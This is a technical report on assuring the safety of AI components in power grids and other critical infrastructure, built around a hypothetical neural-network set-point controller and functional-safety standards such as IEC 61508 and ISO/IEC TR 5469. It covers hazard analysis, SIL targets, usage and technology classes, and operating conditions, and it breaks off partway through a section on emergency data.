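# Safety assurance of AI in energy networks and other critical infrastructure

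## Energy networks, learned components and the meaning of assurance

Safety assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system meets its safety and reliability requirements. Engineers have practised it for decades in power grids, railways, aviation and nuclear plants. Governments class these systems as critical infrastructure because a long failure would endanger lives or stop much of the economy. The established methods assume that somebody wrote down what each part of the system should do. This assumption fails for learned components, such as a neural network that forecasts demand or chooses generator outputs. Their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, and their builders cannot point to the line of code that makes them act as they do. Engineers and regulators therefore have to work out which jobs, if any, such components are safe and reliable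 enough to do.

Electricity networks are well suited to studying the safety assurance of AI. A grid's operating limits are numerical, so anyone with the data can check whether they are met, and AI can be compared with the conventional calculations it might replace, which are still available.

### How a grid stays running

Wires store almost no energy, so generators have to produce power as fast as customers draw it, second by second. When production falls short, the spinning generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its nominal value of 60 hertz in North America or 50 in Europe. Automatic governors on the generators correct small drifts. If a large shortfall lasts, operators have to disconnect customers, a step called load shedding.

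Besides balancing supply and demand, grid operators must keep the voltage at every bus (a node where lines, generators and customers connect) within a few percent of its nominal value, and keep the power through each line and transformer low enough that it doesn't overheat. Power divides among all the available paths according to the laws of circuits, so operators cannot direct it along a single chosen route, and turning up one generator can overload a line in a neighboring state.

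A grid also has to stay within its limits after the loss of any single major element, a requirement called the N-1 rule. Suppose two identical lines connect a wind region to a city, and each can carry 500 MW and is carrying 300 MW. If a storm takes one out, the other has to carry 600 MW, which is over its limit. The grid therefore breaks the N-1 rule even before the storm, when every meter reads normal. To comply, the operator has to limit the two lines to 500 MW in total, half of what they could carry together.

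Grid operators can face more simultaneous problems than their tools and procedures are suited to handle. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a windstorm in 2022 on the grid that PJM operates across all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. PJM faced 16 transmission outages, 10 contingencies and several constraints at once, while its tools and procedures were suited to the ordinary case of one contingency and one constraint. It told the utility American Electric Power to shed load before anything more failed, because the risk of cascading outages was too high.

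A protection relay measures the current and voltage at a piece of equipment. When the readings match a fault, it opens a circuit breaker without an operator's involvement, often within a tenth of a second. Disconnecting a faulted line is a safety function, meaning its purpose is to reach or keep a safe state. But each disconnection shifts power onto the remaining lines, and a chain of individually correct relay actions can black out a region.

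Control-room staff make the slower decisions. At PJM, for example, they include dispatchers, reliability engineers, meteorologists and shift supervisors. Their screens show data from operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. A working group of CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, listed data overload and operators' growing cognitive load among the problems that AI might ease.

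Raw measurements arrive incomplete and noisy, so software first performs state estimation, the calculation of the grid's present voltages and flows from whatever the meters supply. In its standard form it looks for the set of voltages x that minimises

Σⱼ (zⱼ − hⱼ(x))² / σⱼ²

where zⱼ is the reading of meter j, hⱼ(x) is what that meter ought to read if the voltages were x, and σⱼ is the meter's typical error. Take a substation with one line bringing power in and two taking it out. The meters read 100 MW in, and 60 and 55 MW out, which cannot all be right. If the meters are equally accurate and losses are negligible, the estimate comes out at 105 in, and 55 and 50 out, a correction of 5 MW to each. A reading that needs a correction far larger than its typical error points to a broken meter, or a falsified one.

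With the state in hand, operators choose set-points, the targets for each generator's power and voltage. Optimal power flow (OPF) is the calculation of the cheapest set-points that respect the grid's physical limits. It minimises total generating cost while keeping every generator, voltage and line within its range and satisfying a power balance at each bus i:

Pᵢ − Dᵢ = Vᵢ Σₖ Vₖ (Gᵢₖ cos θᵢₖ + Bᵢₖ sin θᵢₖ)

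Here Pᵢ is generation and Dᵢ demand, the V terms are voltages, θᵢₖ is the difference in phase angle between buses i and k, and G and B are constants that describe the lines. A similar equation covers reactive power, which supports voltage but delivers no net energy. AC-OPF is the version that keeps these nonlinear equations in full. AC-OPF solvers can be slow, can return a solution that is not the cheapest, and occasionally find no solution, so operators often use linear approximations.

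The N-1 rule multiplies the computation, because the set-points must also work after the loss of any single component. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) serves more than 27 million customers from about 1,250 generating units, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), and its version of OPF with contingencies takes so much computing that it has to limit the scope of its real-time studies.

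### What AI does in grids in 2026

The uses of AI on grids differ most in how much control the AI has over equipment, which determines how far the effects of a wrong output can spread before a person or a device stops them.

Among learned components, forecasting tools are the most used in live operation and have the least direct authority. They don't move equipment, but people rely on them when committing power plants. ERCOT runs learned tools that predict how much charge the batteries on its system hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. They forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. They average predictions from seven models and use a separate neural network for some extreme weather. In South Carolina, the state-owned utility Santee Cooper is adopting a Google weather model to improve its demand forecasts. Its chief financial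 officer, Tami Wilson, said in Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* that a one-degree error can mean a difference of about 100 MW in demand, and that a utility short of power may pay up to $100,000 an hour for emergency supply.

Engineers also have days or months to notice a mistake when AI is used for inspection, maintenance and planning. Con Edison, which supplies New York City, uses AI to spot possible equipment faults before they affect customers, and the New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone data on vegetation. Planners have begun to use it too. National Grid works with the company GridCARE to find spare capacity for large new customers, and Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT and MIT are working together on machine learning for connection planning.

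Tools that advise operators during live events are mostly still pilots or funded research. After the 2022 windstorm, PJM researchers developed a method that calculates how much load to shed to relieve several constraints together, and uses a clustering algorithm to suggest which distribution feeders could supply the reduction. The method passed its tests, but Walter and colleagues report that an internal discussion concluded an operator would still have to verify each plan before PJM issued it. PJM also ran a more modest pilot of a chatbot that finds passages in the company's manuals and tariff. Over several months, the chatbot did well enough to look useful, though not perfect. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) has a research language model for the grid called eGridGPT, and *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes US Energy Department funding for tools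 that would support operators in real time.

Neural networks are still being researched as fast substitutes for optimal power flow (OPF) solvers. The network learns from thousands of solved cases to map demand directly to set-points, without the solver's repeated calculations. ERCOT lists faster contingency studies among potential uses, and calls its assessment of those uses preliminary.

Learned automatic control of transmission equipment is also at the research stage. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has worked on HADREC, a system that applies reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to emergency control. The nearest equivalent in the field is on the customer's side of the meter. Emerald AI's software responds to a utility's request by slowing or relocating computing jobs at a data centre, and in a British test it cut an AI load by more than a third in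 under a minute. The company stresses that utilities keep full dispatch authority and that both parties agree the limits in advance. Silicon Valley Power, a Californian utility preparing a pilot, wants to be able to override the software with a physical switch. Its chief operating officer told Utility Dive that if a data centre wants faster connection and extra capacity, the utility must have complete control of the breaker on the load side, and that this was not negotiable.

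Utilities have so far adopted language-model agents, which carry out a sequence of steps by themselves, for office work. Santee Cooper intends to use them to run multi-step processes autonomously but would not tell reporters which processes, and Wilson said that accountability and risk management would stay with people. Agents that operate grid equipment are still at the research stage.

### What holds wider use back

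Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that uneven and unauditable outputs were constraining wider deployment. One expert thought most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. That is one person's judgement, but regulators also lack information about how utilities use AI. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reports that New York's Public Service Commission has ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and the policies that govern them. The commission said it did so partly because the extent of use in the state was unclear.

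Missing records directly weaken assurance, because without them engineers cannot investigate near misses or even count failures. To investigate a near miss, an engineer needs the input data, the model version, the model's output and a record of what the operator did next.

PJM's abandoned projects show less familiar ways AI fails in a utility. A model for forecasting power exchanges with neighbouring grids performed very well on some interfaces, and PJM planned to put it into production but ended the project because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain the model. Another project flagged unusual bids in a financial market but gave analysts no procedure for acting on a flag. A third sorted outage tickets to predict when new equipment would go live, but it needed different text processing for each company that submitted tickets, and PJM left the job to human judgement.

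Models need maintenance because an accurate model can become inaccurate even if nobody changes it. Walter and colleagues cite the spring of 2020, when pandemic restrictions lowered PJM's weekday peak demand by 10.4% on average. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. The change is often gradual, which makes it hard to decide when staff should retrain the model or return to a backup.

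ERCOT has similar difficulties. Much of its operational data is incomplete, inconsistent or scattered across departments, and few of its staff are ready to build learned tools because it has hired mainly for power-systems experience. North American cybersecurity rules for the grid also restrict its use of cloud computing. Sean Burri, an infrastructure engineer at Dominion Energy, writes in Utility Dive that old control systems cannot handle fast data streams and that colleagues distrust the results. He says engineers may ignore a model's prediction that power will return in 45 minutes rather than 60 if they cannot see the reasons for it.

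The industry is still interested in AI. PJM devoted its first GridAdvance Summit, in October 2026, to applying AI to its own work. Khan (2026) reports in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that a PJM board member urged the audience towards "responsible optimism".

### Reliability, safety and security

People use these words loosely, and a component can have one of the properties while lacking the others.

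Reliability is the ability to perform a required function, in stated conditions, for a stated time. For a whole grid this means delivering power, and CSIS's *AI for the Grid* treats stability, which depends on the real-time physics of the system, as a core part of reliability. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, for example from a live conductor on the ground, a burning transformer or a hospital losing supply. Security is protection against deliberate interference. Power engineers also use "security" to mean compliance with the N-1 rule, so OPF with contingencies is called "security-constrained" even though it does not deal with deliberate interference.

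Reliability, safety and security are different properties, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. A controller that hands half of its decisions to a backup is unreliable but may be safe. A controller that never misses a deadline is still dangerous if it overloads the same transformer every hot afternoon. An attacker can make either controller worse by corrupting its measurements or training data. An average forecasting error of 1%, for instance, is some evidence of reliability but very little evidence of safety on the worst afternoon of the year.

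### Why the assurance of written software does not carry over

The specification for the software in a simple overcurrent relay might require the breaker to open if current exceeds 800 amperes for 0.2 seconds. A programmer meets that requirement with a comparison and a timer, and a reviewer can read the code and check that every line serves a requirement. Testers then try 799 and 801 amperes, and 0.19 and 0.21 seconds, because the code shows where the behaviour changes. If someone finds a fault, the programmer corrects one line and can argue that the rest still works as before.

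A learned component undermines each of those steps. Its designers can specify the result they want, such as keeping every power line within its limit, but the training data and a numerical score determine the method the neural network learns. A reviewer can read the code, but it is only a short program for multiplying and adding. The behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Testers cannot find where the behaviour changes by reading the code or the weights, so passing tests at two inputs does not by itself justify confidence in the inputs between them. Retraining the network to correct one bad case can also alter its output for all other inputs.

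Walter and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the absence of "discrete code that produces deterministic outputs". The absence of discrete code is the important part, because a network with fixed weights normally does return the same output for the same input, as the relay does. Engineers cannot read why the network produced an output, so they lack a reason to expect good behaviour on untested inputs.

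Comparing learned components with an ideal would be unfair, because hand-written software for grid operation fails too, and it is so long that no reviewer holds all of it in mind. In Texas, according to ERCOT, the existing rule-based method for catching pricing errors has left some issues undetected for more than six months. But once someone finds an error in hand-written software, engineers can at least look for its cause in the code.

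ERCOT places a good deal of hope in explainable AI, a family of techniques for making a model's outputs understandable. One technique, SHAP, calculates how much each input contributed to a given prediction. An operator could learn that a forecast is high mainly because of temperature, and might then catch a faulty thermometer. Such explanations help with trust and diagnosis, but they cannot replace a code review, because explaining one output does not limit what the model will produce later.

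### The running example

From here on, this report illustrates these problems with a single hypothetical system. Its grid is the 118-bus test case, a standard benchmark derived from part of the American Midwestern network of the early 1960s. The grid has 54 generators and 99 loads, with a nominal total demand of 4,242 MW.

A neural network takes the loads as input and outputs a proposed power and voltage for every generator. If the loads include both real and reactive demand, the network has 198 inputs and 108 outputs. It runs every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Even a small network, with three hidden layers of 50 units each, has about 20,000 adjustable parameters.

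A conventional optimal power flow (OPF) solver serves as the fallback controller. It is simpler than the learned controller and already trusted, and it takes over when the learned controller fails or its proposal is rejected. The protection relays are unchanged, and the learned controller cannot change their settings or delay their action.

The solver alone would be fast enough for a grid this small, so nobody would need the neural network. The test case has 186 lines and transformers and 54 generators, which makes 240 single losses to consider under the N-1 rule. A real grid has thousands, and a neural network that answers in milliseconds would let operators study many more of them.

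Small errors by a neural network that sets generators' power targets can endanger the grid. Suppose demand is 4,242 MW and the lines lose another 80 MW as heat, so the generators must supply 4,322 MW, but the neural network's 54 power targets add up to 4,300 MW. The generator that balances the system has to supply the missing 22 MW, and if it is already near its maximum, it exceeds it. The total can also be right but wrongly distributed, so that one line carries 104% of its limit even though the average error across all 108 outputs is very low. Or every flow can be within limits now, but the loss of a single line would overload two others. The relays would not react to any of these problems at first, because no fault has occurred. They would act later, perhaps after an overheated line had sagged into a tree, and would then disconnect that line from a grid already short of capacity.

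## Classifying the AI function and setting its safety target

To set a safety target, engineers list the ways people could get hurt, identify what else would prevent each one, and calculate how often the remaining safeguard can be allowed to fail. This method is part of functional safety, the branch of engineering that covers electronic systems that carry out safety functions. Its general standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) last revised in 2010. Other committees have based their own standards on it, such as IEC 61511 for the process industry.

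Engineers can calculate a safety target for a learned component in the usual way, but they also have to determine whether any accepted method could show that the component meets it.

### Hazards, safeguards and a tolerable failure rate

In IEC 61508 a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. For the neural network that proposes set-points on the 118-bus grid, a first list of hazards might look like this:

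| Bad proposal from the network | Possible harm | What else would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One line carries more than its limit | The line overheats, sags and touches a tree or a vehicle | Operators respond to an alarm; a relay disconnects the line on contact |
| Generation falls short of demand | Frequency drops and customers lose supply | Governors on the generators; automatic load shedding |
| Voltage at a bus is too high | Insulation fails and a transformer burns | Voltage regulators; overvoltage relays |
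| Flows are within limits but break the N-1 rule | The next line failure starts a cascade and a regional blackout | Operators' contingency studies |

Engineers can count two safeguards separately only if they fail independently. A contingency study uses the same state estimate that supplies the network's load inputs, so one bad meter could cause errors in both. The blackout hazard also has the weakest protection, because relay disconnections can help a cascade spread.

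Take the overloaded line, with invented figures. Suppose the network overloads a line once every two years, which is about once in 210,000 runs. Operators fail to relieve the line in time on one occasion in ten, and it then sags until it touches something. One time in fifty, somebody is close enough to die if the line stays live. Without a relay, the expected rate of deaths would be

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001 per year

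or one in 1,000 years. If the company and its regulator will tolerate one in 200,000 years, which is 0.000005 per year, the relay may fail on at most

0.000005 / 0.001 = 0.005

of the occasions when it has to act, or one in 200.

Under IEC 61508, designers should first try to remove the hazard, for example by training the neural network to keep every line below 90% of its limit. Adding a protective device is the second choice, and warnings and instructions for users come last.

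The standard sorts targets like the relay's into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The target limits the probability of failure per demand if the function is needed no more than once a year, and the number of dangerous failures per hour if it is needed more often or continuously.

| SIL | Average probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | The hourly rate as an average interval |
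|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The relay's 0.005 falls in SIL 2. Another company could reach a different SIL for the same relay, because the IEC doesn't assign SILs to functions or prescribe how to derive them. The table stops at SIL 4 because of the limits of current systems. The draft third edition of the standard's first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), describes 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour as the best that fairly complex systems can currently achieve.

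### What a SIL means for software

Electronic parts fail at random at rates that manufacturers can measure, so engineers can calculate whether a relay's hardware meets its SIL. Software failures are systematic, meaning that each has a fixed cause, such as a design error, and recurs whenever the same conditions return. The IEC draft says that in general nobody can quantify their probability, but it allows a manufacturer to claim the target failure rate after meeting all the standard's requirements for avoiding and controlling such faults. A SIL 3 claim for software is therefore largely a claim about how people specified, wrote, reviewed and tested the software.

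A neural network's errors are systematic too, but many of the standard's techniques depend on a written specification and readable code, so they give much less confidence in a network. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, makes a similar point and concludes that developers will need alternative safety arguments to make up for the lost confidence. It recommends precaution where consequences are severe and uncertainty remains. Failure-free test hours are one alternative, but even a modest SIL requires a great many.

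### The ISO/IEC TR 5469 grid

In January 2024 the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually cited as ISO/IEC TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it informs developers without binding them. The report sorts AI components by how far known methods can assure them. It offers this classification only as an example, but later work has adopted it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an identical edition of the report.

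The usage level grades how directly the AI affects a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration from a grid |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system, which can use it to make automatic decisions | A neural network decides when to disconnect a line |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make its decisions automatically | A neural network looks for signs that a relay is wearing out |
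| B1 | Helps engineers develop a safety function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes a relay's trip logic |
| B2 | Helps engineers develop a safety function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool helps to design an alarm that only alerts staff |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A controller changes how often a relay has to act |
| D | Is outside the safety function, and segregation and behaviour control prevent any effect on it | A chatbot searches manuals on a separate computer |

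The grade for a diagnostic tool can change with its importance to safety. If engineers skip manual relay inspections because the neural network reports no wear, safety depends on the network much more than the A2 label implies.

The technology class describes whether known methods are enough to develop and review a component for safety. A component is in class I if developers can build and review it under existing functional safety standards. It is in class II if those standards are only partly sufficient but developers can identify additional requirements and techniques to cover the rest. In class III, existing standards are insufficient and no known additional methods would be enough. One product can contain components from several classes. For example, the C++ library that does a neural network's arithmetic is class I because reviewers can check it as ordinary software, while the trained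 model that runs on it is more likely class II or III.

Combining usage levels with technology classes gives these requirements:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Use the risk-reduction concepts of existing standards | Use those concepts and add a set of requirements suited to the usage level | No known methods reduce the risk enough | Excluded |
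| D | Use the risk-reduction concepts of existing standards | Same as class I | Same as class I | Possible |

For class II, each usage level has its own requirements. Developers start from the existing concepts and add measures from the technical report's chapters on the properties of AI, verification, control measures and development processes. The report contains worked examples but no fixed list of measures for each level, and the measures' effectiveness varies by application. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about how much is enough for the same component.

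Class III has an accepted route only at level D because the safety argument at every other level relies at least partly on the AI behaving acceptably, and nobody has a way to demonstrate that for class III. At level D, the argument relies on the barrier around the AI and on a conventional safety system. Engineers can assess both by existing methods, whatever the AI does.

The exclusion is severe at level C, which includes AI that clearly adds some risk reduction and whose failure would not make the overall risk unacceptable. A class III language model that occasionally gave control-room staff a useful warning could fit that description but would still have no accepted route.

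The report excludes online learning, in which a model keeps adjusting its weights in service, at every level except D. It does so because engineers test the model at one point in time, and each later adjustment moves its behaviour further from what they tested. The developers of the set-point network can still retrain it offline, as long as somebody assesses the new version before it goes into use.

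### The third edition of IEC 61508

The IEC intends to write the technology classes into IEC 61508 itself. The standard's third edition was still unpublished when the final vote on Part 1, the general requirements, closed on 13 November 2026. IEC (2026) lists that part as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, and until then the 2010 edition remains in force.

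The draft of Part 1 that national committees voted on in 2025 covers class I software. It covers class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification on AI and functional safety that ISO and the IEC are still writing. Its scope does not include class III software, although a note permits engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs it.

Part 3, which covers software, is hard to reconcile with this because the scope in the IEC (2025) draft includes both class II and class III. Including class III would help its developers very little, because the draft has no AI requirements of its own and only refers to external guidance, and the guidance in TR 5469 contains no method for class III above level D. The IEC's public summary of the final text of Part 1 also describes the AI changes as a clarification of scope with references to external guidance. The summary does not mention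 class III, so the conflict between the two drafts may have survived into the final text.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is further behind. BSI, the British standards body, justifies the project on the grounds that general standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes the technology difficult for industries to adopt. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will contain requirements for three cases: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI tools that help to design safety functions. Part 3, a collection of examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. The specification was still under development in October, according to *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion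 in confined spaces* (2026), an engineering paper that applies the TR 5469 scheme.

If the new IEC 61508 comes out first, it will refer developers of class II components to a specification they cannot yet obtain. They can use TR 5469 in the meantime, but a technical report contains no requirements for an assessor to certify against.

### Classifying the set-point network

The neural network in the running example is meant to find cheap set-points that respect the grid's limits, while the relays bring the grid to a safe state. The network is therefore not a safety function, which rules out levels A1 and A2. Levels B1 and B2 do not apply either, because nobody used the network to develop the relays.

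The choice is between levels C and D, and C fits better. The AI's proposals change the current in the lines, and the current determines how often the relays have to act. TR 5469 gives this effect, a change in the demand rate on a safety system, as its example of level C. The argument for D is that the AI runs on a separate computer with no connection to the relays, but its proposals still affect them through the power flows.

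The earlier arithmetic shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the network overloads a line five times a year instead of once in two years. The relay then has to act about once in two years instead of once in 20. To keep deaths at the tolerable rate, the relay can fail no more than once in 2,000 demands, so its required level rises from SIL 2 to SIL 3 even though the relay itself has not changed. With another tenfold increase in overloads, the relay would have to act five times a year, and the per-demand column of the SIL table would no longer apply.

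Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an owner also cannot claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years, for a control system unless it is treated as safety-related. The network runs 12 times an hour, so this limit corresponds to one dangerous proposal in 1.2 million. If the hazard analysis depends on a lower rate, the owner has to assure the network as a safety system.

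An owner could try to reach level D by placing a conventional checker between the neural network and the generators to reject any proposal that breaks a limit. The safety argument would then depend on the checker, which would need assurance of its own. The checker would have to test each proposal against the N-1 rule as well as the limits on present flows.

The hydrogen paper assigns level D to a system that might instead belong in level C. Its AI predicts how leaked hydrogen will spread through a confined space and shows the result to operators, while an independent emergency shutdown system performs the safety function. The electronics are well separated, but if operators left a leak alone because of a wrong prediction, the shutdown system would have to act more often. The choice between C and D for such a tool depends on whether assessors count effects that pass through a person's decisions.

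The set-point network could reasonably be placed in technology class II. Its limits are exact formulas, a conventional solver can compute the right answer for comparison, and at about 20,000 parameters it is small enough for some mathematical proof methods. Its developers would still have to produce this evidence, and an assessor could fairly treat the network as class III until they did. The case for class II would be much weaker for a large language model proposing the same set-points.

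The result changes if a neural network takes over a protection function, such as deciding when to disconnect an overloaded line. The neural network is then at level A1, and the target of one failure in 200 demands applies to it directly, with no relay to back it up. The developers would have to meet all the class II requirements for that level, and a class III neural network would have no accepted route. Few engineers are planning this. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, expect AI inside a safety function only in rare cases. They would add several steps to the usual process, including a separate analysis of the risks the AI introduces, data preparation, and monitoring for changes in the input data. Existing functional safety standards do not cover these steps.

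A classification can also become outdated without any change to the AI. If a utility removes a backup relay because the set-point network has performed well for three years, the network now does part of the relay's job and needs a new classification.

### Why a blackout has no agreed SIL

The relay calculation worked because its outcome was a death, and companies and regulators can set a tolerable rate for deaths. A blackout harms people less directly, through failed medical equipment, dark roads or unheated homes, and the harm depends on the weather and how long the power is off. The draft scope of IEC 61508 mainly covers systems whose failure could affect the safety of people or the environment. It lets engineers use the standard to protect equipment where the economic consequences are serious, but gives no method for converting lost supply into a SIL, and the industry has not agreed on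 one.

Grid operators' own N-1 rule, unlike a SIL target, contains no probabilities, so a line that fails every year counts the same as one that has never failed. Converting the rule into SIL terms can give absurd results. Suppose the set-point network breaks the N-1 rule 1,000 times a year, for five minutes each time, and each breach causes a cascade only if one particular line fails during it. If that line fails once a year, the chance of a failure in a given five minutes is about one in 105,000. The expected rate is then one cascade in about 105 years, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This falls within the SIL 1 band, even though the network would be breaking a basic operating rule almost three times a day.

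The calculation is also too optimistic because it treats breaches and line failures as independent. Both become more likely when the grid is heavily loaded or a storm is passing through.

It is more practical to compare the new system with the equipment it replaces. French railways use a principle called *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing one. In the running example, the network would have to cause no more violations of limits and of the N-1 rule, and no larger ones, than the conventional solver does on the same cases. Equal counts would still not mean equal risk, because when the solver fails, it often reports that it found no solution and staff know to step in, whereas the network always returns 108 plausible numbers.

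The set-point network therefore needs at least two targets. The first limits how often the network may create a danger that a relay has to remove, and this target follows from the hazard analysis. The second limits how often the network may break the grid's reliability criteria, and for now the utility and its regulator have to negotiate this target.

### Bright-line rules for industrial control

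Suppliers of control equipment have proposed simpler rules that would not require a separate classification for each project. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from a working group hosted by the International Society of Automation, grades control systems by the consequences of failure and treats generative AI, such as language models, separately from other machine learning. The society has not adopted the briefing as an official position. The group's participants came from ABB, Honeywell, Schneider Electric and other suppliers, and from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's main grids. They supported research by Tim Roxey, a former NERC security chief.

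| Criticality of the controlled system | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest: NERC high-impact systems, nuclear safety-related systems | May guide an operator, who decides; no autonomous action | May act autonomously |
| Middle: NERC medium-impact systems | May recommend specific actions to an operator, who decides | May act autonomously |
| Lowest: NERC low-impact systems | May take limited autonomous actions | May act fully autonomously |

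Fully autonomous generative AI is banned outright in the highest tier. The group's main argument is that a generative model can respond differently to the same or similar inputs, and that formal methods of software assurance do not apply to it. The group regards other machine learning as deterministic and testable.

Fixed rules have practical advantages. The group reports that companies hesitate to invest while regulators give no guidance, and a supplier can design a product around a known rule. A rule can also prevent an AI tool's authority from growing gradually. In one of the briefing's fictional scenarios, operators come to depend on a tool that has proved faster and less prone to error than they are, so they eventually let it control circuit breakers, without anyone making a new safety case for the larger role.

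However, determinism is a poor basis for classification, because a deterministic model can repeatedly make the same error, such as overloading a power line. The group also describes machine-learning algorithms that "learn" and adjust as they are used. TR 5469 excludes this practice, known as online learning, for anything that can affect a safety function.

Another of the briefing's fictional scenarios shows the same weakness. An operator raises the power limit for an electric-vehicle charging station on the advice of an AI assistant, which relied on a forecast from a support vector machine, an older, deterministic kind of machine learning. The forecast is wrong and the feeder disconnects. The bright line would not have prevented this, because a person made the decision and the faulty model was a permitted type.

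The briefing's table and text differ on the set-point network. The table allows machine learning to act autonomously even in the highest tier, but the text recommends restricting any AI that affects the work of a balancing authority, the organisation that keeps supply and demand equal in a region. Choosing generator set-points is a central part of that work.

Nuclear regulators have handled a comparable case without a fixed cutoff. By the early 2010s, American plants were replacing safety-related circuit boards with small computers whose software had well over 20,000 lines, the length some engineers consider the upper limit for formal methods. Plant owners offered performance testing instead of a full formal assessment and discussed the substitution with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it gave final approval. A rule against software too long for formal analysis would have prevented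 those upgrades.

The ban on autonomous language models in the most critical systems is sound for now, because such models are probably class III and TR 5469 provides no route for using class III components in those systems. But TR 5469 describes class III as a gap in known methods at the time of publication, so a component can leave the class when better methods arrive, while a ban on a type of model would stay until someone repealed it. A regulator could instead forbid autonomous control of a high-impact system until an independent assessor has accepted the evidence for class I or class II. The set-point network would then have to meet the same condition as a language model, even though it is deterministic.

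## Defining the conditions in which the model may be used

A target such as one dangerous proposal in 1.2 million runs means little unless it states the conditions it covers. The set-point network might meet the target on ordinary weekdays and miss it badly in an ice storm. Engineers therefore define the network's operating conditions, which are the range of loads, weather, grid layouts and data quality in which the utility may use it. Outside that range the fallback solver takes over, so the utility has to justify the network's behaviour only inside it.

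### Writing conditions that staff can check

A useful condition names something that staff or software can measure before the network's output takes effect. "No severe weather" is a poor condition because two shift supervisors could disagree about it. "No forecast gust above 90 km/h in the next hour" is a better one. For the running example, the conditions might read:

| Quantity | Permitted | What this leaves out |
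|---|---|---|
| Each load, real and reactive | 60 to 100% of nominal | Quiet spring nights, heatwaves, growth in demand |
| Wind and solar output | None connected | Any wind or solar farm built later |
| Layout | All 186 lines and transformers and all 54 generators in service | Maintenance, storm damage, the grid just after any failure |
| Equipment limits | The fixed ratings used in training | Hot, still days, when a line can safely carry less |
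| Measurements | Every load reading present and less than a minute old, with no suspect meter | Failed meters, lost communications, false readings that agree with each other |

The fixed layout is the most restrictive of these conditions, because a large grid nearly always has some equipment out for maintenance. Permitting any one line or transformer to be out would add 186 layouts, and permitting any two would add another 17,205. Power divides differently in each, so the developers would need training cases for all of them. A line failure also takes the grid out of the permitted layout, so the utility cannot use the fast network just when staff want new set-points quickly.

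The conditions should state which substitutions the utility allows for missing data, for how many meters and for how long. Software often fills a gap with the last known value or a zero, and the model will calculate set-points from either. Late data can also cause errors. If demand is rising by 20 MW a minute, readings that are five minutes old understate it by 100 MW.

Narrow conditions are easier to justify but leave more of the work to the solver. The utility can check a year of records to see how often the grid met every condition at once.

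### Ordinary values in unusual combinations

A list of ranges can miss dangerous combinations of values even when each range is correct. Suppose all the loads in the west of the grid are at 100% and those in the east are at 60%. Each load is within its range and total demand looks normal, but the flow between the two halves may be unlike anything in the training data.

Developers can make this worse by drawing each training load independently and at random between 60 and 100%. The highs and lows then cancel. If the 99 loads were equal in size, total demand would average 80% of nominal, with a standard deviation of

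0.4 / √12 / √99 ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points. A hot afternoon with every load at 98% would lie 15 standard deviations from the average, so the network would almost certainly never have trained on one. The real loads differ in size, which widens the spread somewhat, but nowhere near enough.

It helps to sample a system-wide load level first and then vary the individual loads around it. The conditions can also limit total demand and the transfer between regions. Even so, there are too many combinations to list, since ninety-nine loads that are each either high or low make about 6 × 10²⁹. A formal proof can cover all of them at once, but only for some properties and fairly small networks.

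### Why data are scarce for emergencies

Three years of hourly records cover about 26,000 hours, of which a two-day storm accounts for 48. ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that learning can overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions.

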